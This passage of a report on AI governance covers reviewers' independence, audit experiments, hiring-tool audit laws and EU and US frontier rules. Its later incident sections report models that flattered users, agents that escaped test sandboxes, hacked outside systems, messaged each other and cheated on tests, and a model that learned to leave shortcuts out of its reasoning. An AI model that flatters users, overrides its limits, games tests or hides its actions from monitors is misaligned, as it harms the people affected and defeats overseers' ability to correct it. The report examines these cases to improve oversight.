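Support from the top appears stronger in the surveys than in the interviews. Only 10% of the IAPP's respondents said a lack of board support was a problem, whereas Ali's interviewees often named weak support from leaders as their main difficulty. Both may be right, because directors can approve of AI governance in general while a vice president refuses to delay a particular launch. Ali's interviewees were mostly talking about decisions on particular launches. The two groups also had different jobs, and many companies in the IAPP survey were using AI in their own operations, where a delay matters less than it does for a company competing to sell an AI product.

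They also differ on how much progress companies have made. The share of companies with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies rated their responsible AI practices at 2.3 out of 4 on average, up from 2.0 a year earlier. But a survey that counts policies cannot detect decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy without putting it into practice.

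The same companies had become less confident in their response to AI incidents, with the share rating it excellent falling from 28% to 18%. Among companies that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Only 8% of companies reported any incidents, which would be about 40 of the nearly 500 respondents, so a few answers could account for much of that rise. Companies may also have become better at noticing incidents.

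In both surveys and interviews, staff said a lack of suitable measures made their work harder. In the IAPP survey, 61% said a lack of tangible measures made it hard to report on AI governance. Rakova's interviewees had the same complaint in 2019, and so did Hadley's in 2023. One of Hadley's interviewees said companies often fired responsible AI staff first because they scored badly on measures designed for people who write code.

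## Experiments on reviewers' independence and access

An experiment could separate the effect of where a company puts its reviewers from the effect of everything else about that company, which interviews and surveys can't do. For example, a large company could randomly assign reviewers to some product teams at the idea stage and to others just before launch, then compare the products a year later. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, or one that randomly varied whom a company's AI reviewers report to. The closest evidence comes from environmental auditing and accounting, and from studies of engineers that each tested one part of a review, such as the timing of a warning.

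### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The most thorough of these tests took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996 the state required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

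Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these incentives. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
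- The auditor got a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned up to 50% more than the least accurate ones.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but when the engineering colleges measured the same pollutant, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one might expect if they were making up numbers to avoid attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones.

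Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the difference is not explained by some firms being more honest than others.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them. It seldom took severe action over a small breach, but it usually threatened closure or had the electricity cut off when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

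Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. They doubt that some would work alone. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent numbers if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if they weren't assigned at random. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

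The trial strongly supports Homewood and colleagues' worry that outside reviewers of AI companies will go easy on a client they want to keep. It also suggests that paying auditors from an industry fund would not be enough, and that someone should repeat a sample of their tests. Repeating tests would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where the law set a limit and a second team could take the same measurement about ten days later. An AI auditor often has no agreed limit to test against, and the company may have changed the model by the time a second team arrives. Keeping a copy of the audited version would solve the second problem.

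Random assignment also needs plenty of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to get to know a client, which would suit audits of AI developers.

The reform was practical enough for the regulator to extend it in 2015, when Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state so that neither plants nor officials could influence the choice. But all these auditors were outsiders who measured plants already in operation. The trial is therefore good evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor, but it did not test whether a company should review its products earlier.

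### Who receives an internal auditor's report

Schuett's case for an internal audit function relies on auditors telling the board what managers might prefer to leave out. An experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors gives reason to doubt that they always would. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) found that auditors who reported directly to the board's audit committee gave lower assessments of fraud risk than those who reported to management.

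The researchers' explanation is that auditors lowered their assessments out of fear, because they saw more personal threats in reporting a high risk to the committee than in reporting it to management. One possible reason is that an auditor can talk a suspicion over with a manager and perhaps settle it quietly, while taking it to the directors could end the career of a manager the auditor may have to work with the next day. The auditor might also fear being wrong in front of the board.

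This is a problem for supporters of board reporting, because the distortion happens before the auditor submits the report. Directors may then trust a softened warning more than they would the same warning from an executive, because they believe the auditor is independent. Norman and colleagues conclude that the audit committee can itself threaten an auditor's independence.

The result does not show that management is a better place to send reports. The experiment measured what auditors reported, not whether anyone dealt with the risk, and the managers who receive the franker assessments may have the most reason to ignore them. If they do, those assessments are no more useful than milder ones sent to the board.

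The same pressure probably exists at AI companies, but one experiment on fraud is too little evidence to say whether it would be weaker or stronger there. An AI auditor might feel safer, because a report that a model has dangerous abilities may accuse nobody, whereas a fraud report accuses someone of a crime. But the AI auditor's report could delay a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on.

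The Gujarat experiment suggests a remedy, because it stopped auditors' fees from depending on whether the plant's managers liked the report. A company could give its audit committee control over the chief audit executive's pay and dismissal. It could also require auditors to send the same written assessment to managers and directors on fixed dates, so that reporting a high risk would be routine rather than defiant. The fraud experiment tested neither measure, so these are guesses about what would help. But unlike changing who receives a report, they do address what the auditors feared.

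### Early and late warnings to data scientists

The experiment that comes closest to varying the timing of a review used software instead of reviewers. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) built a program that warns data scientists about possible unfairness while they write code. They paid 51 data scientists $80 each to spend about two hours building a model that would approve or refuse loans without human oversight. The researchers had invented the loan records and built discrimination into them, so that the lender had approved 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants.

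The experiment randomly assigned 17 participants to get warnings throughout the task, 17 to get them all near the end, and 17 to get none. Those who got late warnings could still go back and change their work.

| Result | Warnings throughout | Warnings near the end | No warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender to decide on loans | 5 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Used ZIP code, which can stand in for race | 8 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
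| Deleted all applicants with missing data | 11 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Average gap in accuracy between racial groups (F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

Late warnings made almost no difference to participants' use of race and gender. One participant who got them wrote that race was the biggest reason the model refused loans and that this couldn't be fair, but submitted the model anyway. Another had not taken the warnings fully into account because "they only popped up at the end". The participants had been working for less than two hours. A team that has spent six months on a product would presumably be even less willing to start again.

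The late warnings did have some effect. Both groups that got warnings saw, at about the same late point, how their models performed for different races, and both had smaller gaps in the end than the group without warnings. A late check can apparently help people choose between finished models even if they won't rebuild one. It can also leave them uneasy. Of those who got late warnings, 76% said they would not be comfortable with real use of their model, compared with 47% of those who got none.

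Harrison and colleagues consider their groups too small for statistical comparison. If timing made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 5 versus 11 about one time in 12. Several participants said they left out race and gender because of an early warning, which makes the result more believable.

The experiment also shows that an early warning isn't always enough on its own. Five of the 17 people who got one used race or gender anyway, even though they had no manager or launch date to worry about. At least one of them knew this was a problem but wanted the extra accuracy. The program couldn't block those five models, as a gate would have.

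Early warnings were also less effective against the use of ZIP codes than against the use of race itself. The career gaps in the invented hiring assistant pose a similar problem because they stand in for gender. Some participants understood that a piece of data might be a substitute for race but didn't know what to do about it. A human reviewer might do better here than the program, which left the decision to the participants.

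### What engineers know about their data

None of the 34 participants in the loan experiment who got late warnings or no warnings calculated how their model performed for each race or gender, though they could have. This supports giving people such information without waiting for them to look for it.

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they considered a job for a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted to use facial recognition to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd gave the engineers a sample of 171 photographs, deliberately chosen so that 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Some engineers also got a datasheet, the description of a dataset that auditors look for under SMACTR.

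The engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and relied heavily on it to understand them. All the engineers had the photographs, so the datasheet seems to have helped people notice problems they could in principle have seen for themselves.

This is encouraging for companies that require such documents, but the sessions lasted about an hour and eight of the 23 participants were students. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and Boyd thought participants might have been thinking about race and policing more than usual. And even if a datasheet helps an engineer notice a problem, it doesn't give the engineer any more power over a product manager.

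A much larger experiment suggests that fixing the data matters most. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 AI engineers each build an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of ethical issues and technical knowledge of AI ethics, then tested the algorithms on data about 20,000 people. Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. Unexpectedly, about a third of the improvement from better data came from the engineers, who worked harder and responded more to incentives when they had it.

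Cowgill and colleagues' result is a good argument for checking data before training begins, although they did not test reviewers, and predicting maths scores is a much simpler task than training a language model. If most of the bias comes from the data, a reviewer who can make the company pay for a better dataset will probably achieve more than one who can only remind engineers to be careful.

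## Audits required by law, before and after release

None of these experiments tested the effects of legally required AI reviews. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and researchers and a state auditor have since checked the results. Newer laws in Europe, California and New York State require developers to manage risks while they build a system.

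### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless it has had a bias audit, defined as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

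An employer must have the tool audited before first using it, but by then the vendor has usually finished building it and may have sold it to others. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the employer is responsible for the audit, although the vendor may arrange one. The employer can stop using the tool but usually can't retrain it. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to build the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. These rules exclude the in-house auditors that Raji and colleagues wanted, so auditors lose most of the access to training data that made in-house auditing attractive.

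The main calculation is the impact ratio. For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest share. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. This is the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot possible discrimination. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

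Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, the employer could keep using the hypothetical hiring assistant from earlier, which had a ratio of 0.7, after posting that figure. Other laws against discrimination would still apply.

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities that result from how recruiters use the scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are in the top half. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if men have nine of the ten highest scores and recruiters interview only those ten people, a man is nine times as likely as a woman to get an interview.

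### Why so few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

A missing audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails,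 23 said the law did not apply to them.

In interviews for a companion study, several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. A cautious lawyer might recommend withholding the audit, because publishing a low ratio gives evidence to federal regulators and rejected applicants. Withholding it risks at most $547,500 a year in penalties if the city counts one violation a day, and nothing if the city never notices. Other employers may have posted their audits where the students couldn't find them, or still have been looking for an auditor. The number of posted audits is therefore a minimum for the number performed, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

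The same incentive probably makes the tools look better in published results than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began.

### What the posted audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An audit counts toward that 53% if just one of its many ratios is low, so the figure contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to. The 13 distinct reports in *Null Compliance* had about 30 ratios each.

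Missing information made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 120 women, and their impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio rises to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, since the unknown applicants would all have to belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

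A few audits revealed almost nothing about the tools they covered. The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little data from real use, and it sets no standard for the test data. One audit used applicant scores that a program had generated at random, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Employers may also pool their records, so a company can post an audit with little or no data from its own hiring.

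A yearly audit should at least show whether a tool is getting better or worse, but Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 to one from 2024. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one, and without a version number it was hard to tell whether the tool had changed between audits.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. City officials had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its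 hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) points out that the city also received very few complaints. This would be unsurprising even if the hotline had worked, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to call, and the notice meant to inform them may also be missing.

Even so, the law seems to have changed some behaviour. By September 2024 the city hadn't brought any enforcement actions, but some employers had become reluctant to use the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). *Null Compliance* describes one company that said it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. This may have spared some applicants from a biased tool, though human recruiters can also be biased, and the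 law doesn't require yearly audits of their decisions.

Enforcement may now become stricter. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The enforcement agency has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

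### What the European Union asks of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, roughly the company that builds a system or sells it under its own name. The strictest of these apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI inside products such as medical devices.

To sell the invented hiring assistant in Europe under these rules, the firm behind it would have to manage risks throughout the product's life, starting during design. It would have to identify how the assistant could foreseeably harm applicants, examine the training data for bias, and test the assistant against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. A reviewer who did this properly would have a good chance of finding the problem with career gaps before any employer bought the product.

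The firm would also need a quality management system, with written procedures for designing, testing and changing the product and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. Before the first sale, the firm would carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product meets the Act's requirements. Providers of hiring software do this themselves. An outside body must take part mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval.

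After the sale, the firm would have to collect information about how the assistant performs in real use and use it in risk management. It might learn, for example, that recruiters read only the first ten names. A substantial change to the product in June would require a new conformity assessment, even though the firm completed one in January.

The Act regulates the timing of a check in more detail than its force or reporting line. It gives the check some force by barring the company from selling the system without it. But it largely lets the company decide whom the checkers report to, so the person who signs the assessment could work for the product head who wants to launch.

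The EU has postponed these duties, so there is no evidence yet of how they work in practice. They will apply to standalone systems such as hiring software from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists risk management, quality management and conformity assessments among the postponed duties. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for standalone systems would have begun. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to governments that were slow to set up national authorities. Those authorities will need to be better than New York City was at detecting errors in companies' paperwork.

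### Rules for the most capable models

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with them. For models that could cause large-scale harm, the code asks for a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests at chosen points during development. It is also much more specific about reporting lines than the rules for high-risk systems. A company that follows its recommended arrangement divides responsibility like this:

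- **Oversight:** a board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages severe risks.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps them and checks on them. This person may not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

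This is essentially the three lines model with a board committee above it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that companies can still choose how to staff the assurance role, so an outside firm could do much of the work. In July 2026, OpenAI decided to put its safety teams under the vice president of research. That would depart from the separation recommended in the third item if the same executive also held the monitoring role, but OpenAI may have given that role to someone else.

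California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

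However, SB 53 doesn't define good governance. A framework can satisfy the law whether it gives the final decision to the chief executive or gives a risk officer a veto. The law is more specific about complaints, requiring large developers to let employees report serious dangers anonymously and to update their officers and directors on those reports at least quarterly. Anthropic's quarterly update to its board matches this duty.

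New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework for managing risk and to report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Lawmakers rewrote the act in March 2026, and it now closely follows California's law in many respects, including the use of revenue to decide which developers count as large. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two laws. A company that has described its governance and internal use for California will probably have done much of what New York requires.

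The two states could still diverge, because New York's financial regulator has broad power to write further rules under the act (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Since that regulator also supervises banks, it may be more inclined than most regulators to ask who checks a model's developers. Both state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)).

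### Voluntary standards

Companies can also adopt voluntary standards, often because customers ask for them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires internal audits at planned intervals. The company must choose objective, impartial auditors and report the results to the relevant managers. The audit examines the management system, so a company could pass without anyone testing a particular model. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) focuses more on the AI systems themselves. It recommends testing throughout a system's life, including before release and regularly during use, and involving people who did not build the system in the assessments.

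| Rule | When the check happens | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Before an employer first uses a tool, then yearly | An auditor independent of the employer and vendor | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | During development, before sale and during use | Mostly the provider's own staff | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | During development, before release and during use | Separate people for ownership, monitoring and assurance | Voluntary, but the underlying rules are in force |
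| SB 53 | Before release or extensive internal use | Whoever the developer's framework names | In force |
| RAISE Act | Largely as the developer's framework sets out | Whoever the developer's framework names | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | At planned intervals | Impartial internal auditors | Voluntary |
| NIST framework | Throughout the system's life | People including some who did not build it | Voluntary |

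Only Local Law 144 requires an outside check in every case, and it applies at the latest stage of a system's life. The other rules apply earlier and rely more on the company's own staff, and none requires an outside auditor from the start.

### Paperwork or authority

One complaint about compulsory review is that it produces documents instead of better products, and New York City's Local Law 144 is strong evidence for it. An employer could comply by posting a table of ratios based on invented data, and did not have to act on a bad result. The city's system resembles Gujarat's old one for pollution audits, in which the client hired the auditor and nobody routinely repeated the measurements.

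For the ethics staff Ahlawat interviewed, a legal requirement was the strongest argument. Most of the review boards Hadley studied in health care and finance, where regulators were already watching, could stop a system. Reviewers there could warn that a launch might get the company into trouble, while those working under Local Law 144 could only point out that the company had to publish a table.

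The difference probably lies in what the law punishes. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions when the effect is discriminatory, whether or not anyone has done an audit. A company can put its reviewers wherever it likes, but it has a reason to want an honest assessment before it uses the tool. However, a company that finds bias creates evidence against itself, which may discourage some from testing. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, partly addresses this problem. It requires employers to tell people about such tools but doesn't require audits. When someone sues for discrimination, courts can consider the company's efforts to test for bias, as Cunningham and Witt explain.

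The EU's rules for high-risk systems should help reviewers more than Local Law 144 does, because the provider can't lawfully sell the product until the assessment is complete. The law therefore supports a reviewer who refuses to sign. But the provider chooses the thresholds and the reviewer, so a determined product head could ask for lower thresholds or a more agreeable colleague. The code of practice handles this problem better by giving the monitoring job to someone who doesn't run research or products.

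Under SB 53, a reviewer at a frontier developer can point out that ignoring the company's published framework would break the law. The threat of a fine adds little, because the $1 million maximum is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. A delayed launch could easily cost more than the fine. The reviewer's influence therefore depends mostly on how clearly the framework specifies who must approve a release.

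## What incidents and outside reviews reveal

A reviewer's powers matter most when something looks wrong and colleagues want to carry on. Incident reports describe such moments, and the most detailed ones record which check flagged the problem, who was told and what they did next.

Publicly known incidents, like news reports of teams being closed, are a skewed sample because prevented failures seldom become public. The company involved also writes most of the accounts, and a company that investigates itself thoroughly can look worse than one that never checks. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time.

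### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the failure more fully. Engineers had combined several changes that each looked good on their own. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

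OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by people deliberately misusing the model. The company used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

That left two main sources of evidence about how the new version treated people. Experienced staff spent a lot of time talking to it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A small number of ordinary users also tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back over the testers' doubts, but launched it because of the users' response.

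The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and had just trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, the training and the trial will both err in the same direction. The testers did not share this bias, so their doubts deserved more weight than such a vague complaint would normally get.

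The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring after release caught the problem within days, but by then people had already brought personal problems to the faulty version.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even without precise measurements and even when user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

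Before the failure, the testers could only advise. OpenAI has now promised that someone must approve the model's behaviour before every launch, but it didn't say who. If that person is the executive who wants to launch, the testers will be more likely to be heard but will have no more power to delay the launch.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the metrics overrule the testers. That seems right for this update, but OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy before launches that went well. If they had similar doubts about nine harmless updates for every bad one, stopping a launch over any doubt would delay ten updates to prevent one failure. That might be worthwhile if each delay lasted a few days, but it would be harder to defend if each lasted months.

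### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so a stricter launch review would not have prevented it. OpenAI ran the models as agents in a sandbox, which was supposed to isolate them from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

Some of the agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

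In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings. In late May a team had noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The main warnings after that were:

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the research network | Traced the activity to the hacking test and let the test continue |
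| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service, which had then failed | Took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool detected more unusual activity | Investigated and stopped the test |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials linked the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test entirely and cut off outside network access |

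The agents reached the public internet on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, and were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI therefore had a check that ran early enough to raise an alarm 11 days before the agents reached the internet in July, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the second warning, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not realise that agents were messaging one another, or understand why this mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

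A prototype can do damage months before a launch review, or without ever reaching one. It may also have fewer safeguards than a product. OpenAI later ran its products' automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a separate test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. These results are reassuring for customers, but they also mean that OpenAI had stronger safeguards on its products than on a more dangerous experiment.

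Some of the trouble had started in training. OpenAI's investigators reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that led to the incident. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, got full marks, and so learned that copying worked. A reviewer who had looked for this trend in June might have found it, although the investigators knew what to look for and had better search methods than a reviewer would have had in June.

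OpenAI shut down the prototype and stopped training it on 25 July. The company now plans to isolate tests more thoroughly, monitor models' reasoning and centralise its response to incidents. Hacking tests don't restart automatically, and staff review the conditions under which a model may run again. OpenAI expects the tighter security to slow its research, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

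Two members of Congress cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. That could help in an emergency, but OpenAI was already able to stop the test on 27 June. The company needed someone who would recognise the danger and had clear authority to act on it, or a rule that paused the test until someone senior had looked at it.

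### Other escapes during testing

On 30 July Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told in the instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering records for METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched some 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for an outside review had revealed a gap in the company's own investigation before METR examined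 the records.

In nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, its normal practice at the time, and has since stopped doing so. Independence from the developer makes a tester's findings more credible, but an independent test can still be unsafe, so someone needs to review the plan for a dangerous test whether the testers work for the company, a contractor or a government.

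Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to weak operational security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so its reviewers had probably noticed them before anyone noticed the resulting incidents. Publishing these findings did not ensure that the people running tests acted on them.

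### Google's mistake in training

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is cheating, but a mistake in training can make this check misleading. Google described one such mistake in October 2026 (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). It had penalised a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

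To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. The results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training.
- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning.
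- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had become much more honest. If the 26% rise reflects actual shortcuts, a model that took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently, would take 1,260 by the end. It would take about 459 of those silently, roughly four times as many as at the start.

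Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. One small run isn't enough to tell how large the effect would be in a leading model.

A tester with only the finished model could have compared its actions with its reasoning and found that the reasoning omitted a third of its shortcuts. But someone had to examine the training itself to find that this share had tripled during it and that a misplaced penalty was responsible. Asking the model to disclose its shortcuts would be a poor substitute for correcting the penalty and retraining.

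Such a mistake could also weaken every later check that relies on a model's reasoning. OpenAI made monitoring this reasoning part of its plan after the Hugging Face incident, in which models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the evaluator. Investigators could find these attempts because the models' reasoning was "highly explicit" about them. If OpenAI had trained the models to leave such attempts out of their reasoning, investigators would have had much less evidence.

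### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

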